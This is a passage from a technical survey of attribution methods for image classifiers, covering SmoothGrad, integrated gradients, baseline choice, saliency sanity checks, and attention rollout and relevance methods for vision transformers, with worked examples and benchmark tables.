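The best-looking maps came from a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 percent of the range between the image's lowest and highest values, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. If the fluctuations in the 50 maps were independent, averaging would shrink them by a factor of about seven. But noise of 10 to 20 percent is easy to see, since it amounts to about 26 to 51 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The smoothed map therefore describes the network's behaviour across noisy versions of the photograph rather than its sensitivity at the original.

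The researchers evaluated the maps by eye on 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. They also averaged integrated gradients over noisy copies of each image and thought this improved the maps. They acknowledged that the specks might accurately show scattered pixels that the network relies on, in which case smoothing would remove information.

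Smoothing can also add noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that many noisy copies contain values outside the valid range, such as pixels brighter than white. With a $\sigma$ of 20 percent, a pixel at 250 out of 255 exceeds the range in almost half the copies. The paper estimates that out-of-range samples account for up to 12.6 percent of a SmoothGrad map.

### Saturation along the path

Averaging along a path should help with noise too, since it also combines many gradients. But the samples are of unequal value. Suppose the probability of "zebra" at a fraction $a$ of the way from the reference image to the photograph is

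$$P(a) = \text{sigmoid}(20a - 5) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(20a-5)}}.$$

The probability starts at 0.007, reaches 0.5 a quarter of the way along the path and 0.993 at the halfway point, and ends just short of 1. The second half of the path contains half the samples but only 0.7 percent of the change in probability.

Completeness requires the attributions from the second half to add up to that small change, 0.0067, but it doesn't limit the individual pixels. One pixel could collect +0.05 there and another −0.05 without changing the total. Slopes that cancel this way carry no information about how the probability rose, but they still go into the map, so the second half can add noise and very little signal.

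How much noise it adds depends on why the curve is flat. Here the sigmoid flattens the curve and also shrinks every pixel's slope by the factor $P(1-P)$. If the logit's slopes stayed the same size along the whole path, the second half would also contribute less than 1 percent of the noise. If the logit itself levels off inside the network, its slopes must nearly cancel along the direction of the path, but each can still be large and add noise.

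Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured this on logits. They cut the path at the first point $a^*$ where the logit had completed a fraction $\psi$ of its total rise:

$$a^* = \inf\{a : F(x' + a(x-x')) > F(x') + \psi\,(F(x)-F(x'))\}.$$

They computed one map, Left IG, from the path before the cut and another, Right IG, from the path after it. The two add up to the ordinary map. With $\psi = 0.9$, completeness means that Left IG contains 90 percent of the total attribution and Right IG contains 10 percent. They tested this with three convolutional networks on 2,500 ImageNet photographs, using a reference image of zeros and 200 steps.

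| With the cut at 90 percent of the rise | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position of the cut on the path | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of Right IG relative to Left IG | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Similarity of the full map to Left IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of the full map to Right IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion score, Left IG | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
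| Deletion score, full map | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Deletion score, Right IG | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

Size means the Euclidean norm, and similarity means the cosine, which is 1 for maps that differ only in scale. Right IG, the part of the path with a tenth of the signal, produced a larger map than Left IG on all three networks, and the full map was more similar to Right IG than to Left IG. With the cut at 99 percent of the rise, Right IG was still 1.6 times the size of Left IG on Inception-v3, but only about three quarters of its size on VGG-19.

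Miglani and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the greater length of the part after the cut, where individual gradients were smaller but more numerous. This fits Inception-v3, where the later part was about two and a half times as long as the earlier one. On VGG-19 the two parts were about equally long on average, so length can't fully explain the imbalance there, although a few extreme photographs could have pulled up the average ratio.

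The deletion score is the area between two curves of the model's output, one recorded as pixels are removed from the highest attribution downward and the other from the lowest upward, both in steps of 10 percent. A larger area means a better ranking. Left IG beat the full map by 11 to 17 percent, a modest gain for discarding most of the path. It was also somewhat more stable. After small random changes to the photograph, the largest relative change in the map was 0.53 for Left IG against 0.57 for the full map on Inception-v3, and 0.60 against 0.71 on VGG-19.

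They deliberately used logits and warned that the effect of a softmax depends on where the probability levels off. When it levels off near 1, the softmax shrinks the saturated gradients. But if it levels off at 0.5 because the network gives two breeds of dog equal probability, the factor $P(1-P)$ stays at its maximum for the rest of the path. They advised plotting the score along the path before relying on the map.

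### Rerouting the path and reweighting the steps

Cutting the integration path discards the same part of it for every pixel. In one example from *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), a single gradient taken 2 percent of the way along the path gave an explanation that the paper described as excellent. The paper proposed concentrating the computation where the logit changes fastest.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* replaced the straight-line path with an adaptive one. On the straight line, every pixel changes at every step, so all the fluctuations in a background pixel's slope enter its attribution. Guided IG computes the gradient before each step and moves only the pixels with the smallest absolute slopes towards their values in the photograph. A background pixel can therefore reach its final value while its slope is small, and the influential pixels change later. The path ends when all pixels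 match the photograph. Guided IG is still a path method, so it satisfies completeness.

In a *Guided Integrated Gradients* example with a flower pot, the guided map had less noise outside the pot than the map from ordinary integrated gradients. Some of this reduction is built in, because the method changes each pixel at points on the path where it will accumulate little attribution. The images on a straight path can be processed in parallel because they are known in advance, but those on a guided path must be processed in sequence because each depends on the gradient at the previous one. The guided path can also be longer by a factor of up to $\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ inputs, or about 388 for an image with 150,528 values, though this limit is a poor guide to the typical length.

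Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, kept whatever path the user had chosen and changed how each step divides its credit. Their Important Direction Gradient Integration takes the gradient $g$ at the start of a step and the actual change in score $\Delta F$ over the step, and gives pixel $i$

$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,\Delta F.$$

The method replaces each step with one in the direction of the gradient, just long enough to produce the same change in score, $\Delta F$, and discards the rest of the movement as noise. The shares add up to $\Delta F$ at every step. Where the score is flat, $\Delta F$ is close to zero, so the step adds almost nothing to the map, however large the gradient is. In the zebra example, the second half of the path would contribute 0.7 percent of the map.

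Yang and colleagues report that this greatly improved three integrated-gradients-type methods on many measures. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024), which re-examined the framework, treats the number of steps as an important setting. This is plausible because the formula uses a single gradient to represent each whole step.

A linear model shows the drawback of this reweighting. In the investment example of Ancona and colleagues, integrated gradients from zero correctly credits the two investments with 105,000 and 10,000 dollars. The formula above divides the same total in proportion to the squares of the slopes, 1.05 and 10, so the first investment gets about 1,250 dollars and the second about 113,750. It ignores how far each input moved, so a pixel with the same value in both images can receive credit. The attributions are complete, but their ranking within a step depends only on sensitivity,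 so a better deletion score may reflect sensitivity rather than each input's contribution.

*IG2* (2024) changed both the reference image and the path. Its motivating example is a score equal to the larger of two inputs. Along the straight line from zero, the smaller input never affects the score, so integrated gradients assigns it no attribution, while the new path from a different reference assigns it some. The example also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a path from that of its starting point.

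### Choosing the reference image

With a black reference image, integrated gradients gives black pixels zero attribution. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) demonstrated this in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, using Inception V4 and a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts were missing from the map. A reference image of any other constant colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour.

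"Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" links the problem with a zero reference to the meaning of "absent". A medical model might take blood sugar as an input and correctly learn that very low values are dangerous. With a reference of zero, a blood sugar of zero would get no attribution, although it would be fatal. Zero is a real value on the scale and doesn't mean that the measurement is missing, and the same is true of black in a photograph.

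They compared several alternatives:

- The maximum-distance reference sets every colour value to whichever end of its range is further away. No pixel is left without a distance to travel, but the result is close to a negative of the photograph, so it contains a lot of information about the picture it should be blank for.
- A blurred copy of the photograph looks to people like missing information. It favours fine detail, because pixels in smooth areas hardly change when blurred.
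- Random noise, drawn evenly from the whole range or from a bell curve around each pixel's value, has no single blind colour. Any one sample will still match some pixels by chance.

Averaging over many references reduces the accidents of a single sample. For a distribution $D$ of reference images, the averaged method, called expected gradients, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

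In practice, the software picks a reference and a position on the path at random, computes one gradient, and repeats this a few hundred times. Training photographs can serve as $D$, in which case "absent" means "replaced by the content of another photograph at the same place". The attributions add up to the difference between the score of the photograph being explained and the average score of the references.

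Sturmfels and colleagues observe that, with noise around the photograph as the reference, the expected gradients formula looks much like SmoothGrad multiplied by the input. The two can still give very different results on a linear model. SmoothGrad multiplied by the input correctly gives each pixel $w_i x_i$. Expected gradients gives each pixel $w_i$ times its average difference from the reference, which is zero when the noise is unclipped and centred on the photograph. The choice of reference can thus remove the whole signal and still satisfy completeness, since the average reference has the same score as the photograph.

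They then deleted the top-ranked pixels in 1,000 correctly classified photographs and tracked the logit. References drawn from training photographs or uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did equally well when they deleted pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a reference scores better when it resembles what replaces the deleted pixels. When they instead deleted a box around the centre of mass of each map, all the methods scored about the same and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because objects tend to be in the middle of photographs.

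The article does not name a best reference. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) later found that training photographs also have problems as references, because they often lead integrated gradients to overestimate the importance of irrelevant background.

### Multiplying by the image

*SmoothGrad* warned in 2017 that multiplying a gradient by pixel values can make a map look sharp only because the photograph is sharp. An edge between black and white appears in the product even if the gradient has no edge there.

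Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this worry by replacing the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random ones in 17 stages, from the output down. A map that explains what the network has learned should change beyond recognition. The plain gradient map did, but the maps from input-times-gradient and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a small bird after several stages.

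When Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values, the ranking of pixels stayed similar to the original as they randomised the network's layers, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels, then compared the resulting maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. On handwritten digits, many attributions changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained clearly visible. An analyst could mistake such a map for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing about digits that would apply to new images.

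A short calculation accounts for the difference between signed and absolute maps. Let $x$ be the brightness of a pixel, and let $u$ and $v$ be its gradients in two unrelated networks, independent of each other and as likely to be positive as negative. The signed products $xu$ and $xv$ are uncorrelated. For the absolute values,

$$\text{Cov}\big(|xu|, |xv|\big) = \mathbb{E}|u|\;\mathbb{E}|v|\;\text{Var}\big(|x|\big),$$

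which is positive unless all pixels are equally bright. With normally distributed gradients and brightness spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is about 0.3, and all of it comes from the photograph.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had raised this issue before the full experiment appeared, in response to the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* by Adebayo and colleagues. They repeated that paper's test, which had reported only absolute values, for integrated gradients on 50 handwritten digits. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in such an image are black, so with a black reference they get an attribution of zero in every network. These shared zeros alone push the rank correlation close to 1. Among the remaining pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. Multiplying by the image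 would by itself produce a similar value, since two random gradients multiplied by the same digit had an average correlation of 0.424. When the signs of the attributions were kept, the correlation fell to zero.

They also noted that the attributions of a randomised network add up to almost zero, because its score barely changes between the reference and the digit. Heatmaps hide this when the software stretches each one to the full range of colours. They argued that the test had not shown integrated gradients to be insensitive to the weights, but they did not claim to have shown that its maps are trustworthy, and they agreed that people need better ways to display them.

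The two sides disagree less about the facts than about which version of the map matters. The signed values depend on the trained weights, but the picture most people look at, with the signs removed and the colours stretched, depends partly on the photograph regardless of the weights. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) reached the same view of multiplying by the input, but found that conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text.

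One response was to alter the maps. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes a map for every class and keeps only the pixels that are more relevant to the chosen class than to the others. It reported that input-times-gradient passed the tests with this change. On ImageNet, explaining one class requires computing maps for all 1,000.

Sturmfels and colleagues questioned whether a method should have to produce different maps for trained and untrained networks. They built a dataset of digits in which the brightness of scattered noise indicated the label. The maps for a network with over 99 percent accuracy looked the same as those for an untrained one, but the method was not at fault because the accurate network relied on the noise.

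Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more general flaw. A method does better on these tests when its maps before and after randomisation are less alike, and two maps of pure noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be. Binder and colleagues proved a version of this for the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two images look. The noise from shattered gradients therefore helps a method pass. The plain gradient and input-times-gradient benefit most, and integrated gradients benefits somewhat less because averaging smooths out part of the noise.

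They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when some layers are randomised. If a patch of grass has no effect on the output of the lower layers, it stays irrelevant however the layers above are randomised. Residual connections preserve even more, because they carry signals around a randomised layer. In a ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

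Binder and colleagues then compared the randomisation results with a test that covered parts of each photograph with blurred patches and checked whether the output changed as the maps predicted. The ranking of the methods largely reversed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients in the backward pass, had done worst in the randomisation tests but now clearly outperformed the plain gradient, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, the family from which the relevance methods for vision transformers descend, also clearly outperformed those three.

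## Attention and relevance methods for vision transformers and the tests that came with them, 2020 to 2021

Attention weights seemed to be an alternative to noisy gradients because each token's weights add up to one, so they look like shares of importance among the patches. Researchers first used the weights alone and soon combined them with gradients and relevance scores. The tests they used to compare these methods became common in later work on vision transformers.

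### Raw attention and rollout

Raw attention is the simplest of these methods. It averages the last layer's attention matrices over the heads, takes the class token's row, and uses that row's 196 patch weights as the map.

This method's weakness is that the tokens have already mixed by the last layer. The token that started as the top left patch has absorbed content from all over the image, so a high weight on it doesn't mean that the top left corner mattered. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the content back to the input tokens it came from. They developed it for text a few months before Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer and used rollout to illustrate it.

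Rollout treats each attention weight as the share of content that one token passes to another. Because of the residual connection, a layer with attention matrix $A$ turns the tokens $V$ into $V + AV = (A + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again, and multiplying the layers together gives the total share that each original patch contributes:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R^{(l)} = \hat{A}^{(l)}R^{(l-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I.$$

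Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens: the class token, a patch showing a zebra and a patch showing an elephant. In layer 1, every token attends to these three with weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). In layer 2, the class token attends to them with weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Raw attention uses only the layer 2 weights, so it ranks the elephant patch far ahead of the zebra patch.

For rollout, the rows of $\hat{A}^{(1)}$ are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the class token, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for the zebra patch and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for the elephant patch. The class token's row of $\hat{A}^{(2)}$ is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Its rollout is therefore

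$$0.6\,(0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.1\,(0.1, 0.8, 0.1) + 0.3\,(0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25).$$

The zebra patch now scores higher than the elephant patch, 0.35 to 0.25. Its score is the sum of three routes: 0.18 went directly to the class token in layer 1, 0.08 stayed in the zebra token until layer 2, and 0.09 passed through the elephant token. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) gives the same kind of sum over routes for a text model.

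Attention rollout produces the same map for an image whether the class being explained is "zebra" or "elephant", because it uses only the attention matrices, and the classes come in later, when the model turns the final class token into scores. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs. Its map doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the zebra score, since attention weights are never negative.

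Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the missing verb in a sentence such as "the key to the cabinets …" is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with those from raw attention and rollout. In the last layer, the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. However, raw attention from the first layer reached 0.69, so rollout's advantage depended largely on the layer used for comparison.

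They also used the gradient with respect to the input as a reference measure of importance. Rollout's correlation with it was 0.54 in the last layer, compared with 0.46 for raw attention. On DistilBERT, a larger language model that they tested on 100 sentences, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.09, and they varied by about 0.2 from sentence to sentence. These results are weak evidence for rollout, which became a standard choice for images.

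Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the largest flow from each input token to the output. It agreed with the gradient somewhat better than rollout did (0.61 in the last layer of the six-layer model), but it is much slower. According to their formulas, its computation grows with $d^2n^4$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, compared with $dn^2$ for rollout. The two expressions differ by a factor of about 466,000 for ViT-B/16, and attention flow is rarely used for images.

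Rollout also has a practical limit, because it requires a class token that attends to all patches in every layer. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, only one of seven vision transformers, ViT-B/16, had this structure. Integrated gradients and input-times-gradient ran on all seven.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Relevance methods start at the class score, so they can in principle give each class its own map. The parent of the family is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It assigns the output unit for "zebra" a relevance equal to its score, assigns zero to all other classes, and passes the relevance down one layer at a time. Let $x_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ji}$ its weight into unit $j$ of the next layer. The basic rule is

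$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\; r_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i} w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j.$$

Each unit hands its relevance down in proportion to what each input contributed to it, and the tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

For $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ at the point (3, 1), the rule starts with a relevance of 1 and a $z$ of 1. It assigns 3 and −1 to the inputs, the same values as input-times-gradient, so the total is again too large by 1.

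The two methods agree on any ReLU network built from ordinary weighted sums, as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. Suppose the relevance of every unit in one layer equals its activation multiplied by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, so that $r_j = x_j g_j$. If the unit is on, its activation equals $z_j$, so $r_j / z_j = g_j$. If it is off, its relevance is zero and no gradient passes through it. In the layer below, the rule therefore gives

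$$r_i = x_i \sum_{j\ \text{on}} w_{ji}\, g_j = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

The assumption holds at the output, where the relevance is the score and the gradient is 1, so it holds at every layer down to the pixels. Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that max pooling preserves the equality, because both methods send everything to the unit that held the maximum.

Ancona and colleagues described how the gradient and the basic LRP rule differ for activation functions other than ReLU. For a unit that computes $f(z)$, the gradient uses the slope $f'(z)$, while the basic LRP rule uses the ratio $f(z)/z$. For ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For a sigmoid at $z = 0.01$, the slope is 0.25 but the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful maps on networks with such units and suspected that these large ratios were the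 cause.

A vision transformer uses GELU, for which the ratio of output to input stays small but can have the opposite sign from the slope. At $z = -1$ the slope is −0.08 and the ratio is 0.16. Attention also breaks the equality, because it multiplies weights by values that are both computed from the image, and Ancona and colleagues' result excludes such products. A row labelled "LRP" in a table for vision transformers therefore can't replace a missing row for input-times-gradient.

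### Combining attention with gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined relevance, gradients and rollout in one method. This report calls it Chefer relevance, though other papers call it Transformer Attribution. It works in four steps:

1. It passes relevance back from the chosen class through the whole network, with a version of LRP that keeps only non-negative contributions. In the example above, this version would give the whole relevance of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$.
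2. For each layer, it collects the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of every attention weight and the gradient $\nabla A^{(b)}$ of the class output with respect to that weight.
3. It multiplies the two, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads ($\mathbb{E}_h$) and adds the identity matrix.
4. It multiplies the layers together as rollout does and takes the class token's row.

With $B$ layers counted from the input, the formulas are

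$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+}\Big], \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(B)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(2)}\bar{A}^{(1)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $^{+}$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The software arranges the 196 patch values in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges it smoothly to the size of the photograph.

At residual connections, plain LRP can assign relevances much larger than their total, and these can grow from layer to layer. For example, if the two inputs to an addition are 1,000 and −999, they add up to 1 but get relevances of 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two relevances so that each input gets about half of the total, and they apply a similar correction in the attention layers to keep the total constant there.

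A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped the LRP step. Their gradient-weighted attention (GAE), which other papers also call Transformer-MM, replaces the relevance of an attention weight with the weight itself:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R.$$

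$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the software applies the update once per layer. The product inside the brackets is input-times-gradient with attention weights in place of pixels. GAE is also much easier to program than LRP, because it needs only the attention weights and their gradients, while LRP requires a custom version of every layer.

The zebra and elephant example shows how the gradient makes the map depend on the class. In layer 2, the class token's attention weights were 0.2 for the zebra patch and 0.6 for the elephant patch. Suppose the gradients of the zebra score with respect to those weights are 2 and −1. The products are 0.4 and −0.6, and the negative one is removed, so only the zebra patch gets credit in this layer. If the gradients of the elephant score are −1 and 2, the products are −0.2 and 1.2, and only the elephant patch gets credit.

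Both methods remove negative products, so they cannot mark evidence against a class, whereas a signed map from integrated gradients can. They also produce one number per patch, so there is no need to choose how to combine 768 pixel attributions.

### Most-first and least-first deletion

Chefer and colleagues evaluated the 2020 method in two ways. In the first, they deleted pixels in the order given by the attribution map and measured how quickly the model failed. They called the two versions of this test positive and negative perturbation.

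Most-first deletion removes pixels in order from highest to lowest attribution. If the map correctly identifies what the model relies on, performance should drop sharply early on, so a small area under the performance curve is good. Least-first deletion reverses the order, so performance should stay high through much of the deletion and a large area is good.

Here are two invented curves for one photograph, recording the probability of "zebra":

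| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Least-first | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Joining the points with straight lines and adding up the strips gives the areas:

$$\text{most-first: } 0.25\left(\tfrac{0.9 + 0}{2} + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1\right) = 0.2875,$$

$$\text{least-first: } 0.25\left(\tfrac{0.9 + 0}{2} + 0.85 + 0.8 + 0.6\right) = 0.675.$$

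A random map would give roughly the same area in both directions, so the gap between the two areas, here 0.3875, is a convenient measure of how informative the ranking is. Miglani and colleagues used this gap as their deletion score for convolutional networks.

Chefer and colleagues tracked accuracy instead of probability. As they deleted pixels, they recorded the share of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for which the model's top prediction was still correct, then computed the area under the accuracy curve between 10 and 90 percent of pixels removed. They ran the test once with maps for the predicted class and once with maps for the true class.

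The deletion test uses only the order of the pixels. Squaring every value in a map without negative numbers would leave its score unchanged, so completeness does not in itself improve the score of integrated gradients. The objection about damaged images that Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017 also applies to this test.

### Comparing maps with object outlines

Their second test used ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs from 445 categories with the outline of the object marked. It treats the attribution map as an attempt to trace the object and scores the attempt with three measures:

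- Pixel accuracy marks every pixel whose attribution is above the map's own average and counts the share of pixels on which the marked area and the outline agree.
- Intersection over union divides the number of pixels that are both marked and on the object by the number that are either. The mean version (mIoU) usually averages this figure for the object with the same figure for the background.
- Average precision needs no threshold. It lowers the cut-off step by step and averages the share of marked pixels that lie on the object. Its mean over the test is the mAP.

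Suppose an object covers 20 of an image's 100 patches, and the map marks 30 patches, 15 of them on the object. The map matches the outline on those 15 patches and on 65 background patches, so accuracy is 80 percent. Intersection over union is 15/35, or 43 percent, for the object and 65/85, or 76 percent, for the background, which gives a mean of 60 percent. A map that marked nothing would also reach 80 percent accuracy, but its mean intersection over union would be only 40 percent. Accuracy is therefore the weakest of the three measures when objects are small.

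Thresholding each map at its average value probably suits patch methods better than pixel methods. An enlarged 14 by 14 grid becomes a few solid regions, while a speckled gradient map becomes scattered dots that leave gaps inside the object and spread across the background. The gradient map could therefore score lower even if it put the same total attribution on the object.

Chefer and colleagues acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether a map should cover the whole object or only the few places that decide the label. They avoided the controversy and aimed for better results on the benchmarks the field accepted. That is reasonable for an engineering paper, but a high segmentation score shows only that the map matches the object's outline.

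### The first scores

The table shows ViT-Base results in percent, with maps for the predicted class. The last row comes from the 2021 paper, which repeated the deletion test on this model. The gap column is the difference between the two deletion scores.

| Method | Most-first (lower is better) | Least-first (higher is better) | Gap | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.55 | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
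| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.46 | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 30.85 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Chefer relevance | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |
| GAE | 17.32 | 54.61 | 37.29 | – | – | – |

The LRP row used the rule that keeps only positive contributions. Its gap of 1.55 points suggests that its ranking was hardly better than chance. Partial LRP runs relevance back only as far as the last attention layer and uses it to weight that layer's heads. The 2021 paper labels partial LRP "LRP", so a reader who compares the two papers could wrongly conclude that LRP's most-first score had improved from 41.94 to 19.64.

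Chefer and colleagues say they lead the deletion tests by a large margin. This is fair for LRP and Grad-CAM, but rollout comes within 3 points on most-first deletion and about 1 point on least-first deletion, even though it produces the same map for every class. Class-specific maps may not improve deletion scores much, because a typical ImageNet photograph has one main object. When Chefer relevance made its maps for the true class, its scores improved by only about 1 point, to 16.04 on most-first deletion and 55.04 on least-first. The clearest evidence that its maps depend on the class is a set of photographs with two objects, which the paper presents for readers to judge by eye.

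Chefer and colleagues tested variants of their method to see which parts mattered. When they replaced the gradients with attention weights, the most-first deletion score worsened from 17.03 to 18.23 and the mean intersection over union fell from 61.95 to 59.88. When they used only the last layer, without multiplying the layers together, the figures were 18.01 and 59.93, still better than every earlier method in the table on both measures. The same calculation on a layer near the input did much worse, at 27.33 and 39.06.

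GAE and Chefer relevance are almost tied on ViT-Base, and Chefer and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the LRP step was unnecessary. GAE had a clearer advantage on other architectures. For DETR, an object detector with a separate encoder and decoder, Chefer and colleagues turned the maps into object masks for 5,000 photographs and measured average precision. GAE scored 13.1 percent, an adapted version of Chefer relevance scored 7.2 percent, and rollout scored 0.1 percent. They had lowered the overlap required for a match from the usual 0.5 to 0.2 because a stricter threshold left the older methods only slightly better than chance.

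### The missing rows for integrated gradients

Neither integrated gradients nor input-times-gradient appears in these tables. The only gradient method is Grad-CAM, originally designed for convolutional networks. It weights each feature map in a late layer by its average gradient, then sums the weighted maps. Chefer and colleagues adapted it by using the class token's last-layer attention maps, one per head, as the feature maps.

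Grad-CAM's poor result is weak evidence about gradients with respect to pixels, or about gradients in general. On the same layer, the paper's own combination of gradients and relevance scored 18.01 on most-first deletion, where lower is better, against Grad-CAM's 34.06. One difference is that Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all patches, which discards how the gradient varies between them.

The 2020 paper reviews integrated gradients, input-times-gradient and SmoothGrad, and remarks that in practice they give similar maps for different classes. This is plausible for unsigned maps, which partly reproduce the photograph. But it doesn't explain leaving these methods out of the table, which includes raw attention and rollout even though both are class-blind by construction. Computation is a better reason to leave out integrated gradients, since 20 steps for each of 50,000 photographs require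 a million forward and backward passes. Input-times-gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass per photograph.

Later papers brought integrated gradients into the picture as a component of new methods. Yuan, Li and colleagues, in *Explaining Information Flow Inside Vision Transformers Using Markov Chain*, a 2021 workshop paper, proposed transition attention maps. The method starts with the class token's attention in the last layer and follows it down through the lower layers, keeping half of the current values at each step, much as rollout does. It then multiplies the result by

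$$W = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F_c\big(\tfrac{k}{m}X\big)}{\partial A^{(B)}}\right), \qquad m = 20.$$

Like integrated gradients, this method averages gradients along the path from a zero image to the photograph $X$, but it takes them with respect to the last layer's attention weights. It doesn't multiply the average by the change along the path, so the result does not satisfy completeness.

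Their deletion tables compare the new method with raw attention, rollout and Chefer relevance, and have no row for integrated gradients on pixels. The closest they come is an experiment in which they replaced the path average with the plain gradient at the photograph:

| Weighting in transition attention maps | Most-first | Least-first | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 21.36 | 57.97 | 71.32 | 83.06 | 53.08 |
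| Path average | 20.30 | 59.94 | 76.21 | 85.29 | 58.54 |

The path average was better on all five measures, most clearly on segmentation. This is modest evidence that averaging along a path still helps on a transformer, at least for attention weights. It doesn't show how integrated gradients performs on pixels.

Comparing scores across papers is risky. Yuan and colleagues measured deletion from 0 to 90 percent, while Chefer and colleagues measured it from 10 to 90 percent. For the three methods that both papers include, Yuan and colleagues' deletion scores are 4.0 to 4.7 points higher. Their new method's most-first score of 20.30 looks worse than the 20.05 for rollout in Chefer and colleagues' table, but it is better than the 24.10 for rollout in their own. They also set the segmentation threshold at 30 percent of the map's maximum instead of at the map's average.

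Their best results, 19.67 on most-first deletion and 61.53 on least-first, came from stopping the descent at layer 4. They tried twelve stopping points and appear to have chosen the best one using the same test, so their lead over Chefer relevance (21.06 and 58.73) looks somewhat larger than it would on new photographs.

In *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023) treated integrated gradients as the simplest case of their own method, which can vary internal quantities as well as the image. For vision transformers, it moves the image along its path and scales the attention matrices of the last one or two layers up from zero. At each combination of steps, it multiplies the attention weights by their gradients and combines the layers as rollout does. With ten steps for each quantity, using the image and one layer requires 100 combinations,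 and adding a second layer raises this to 1,000.

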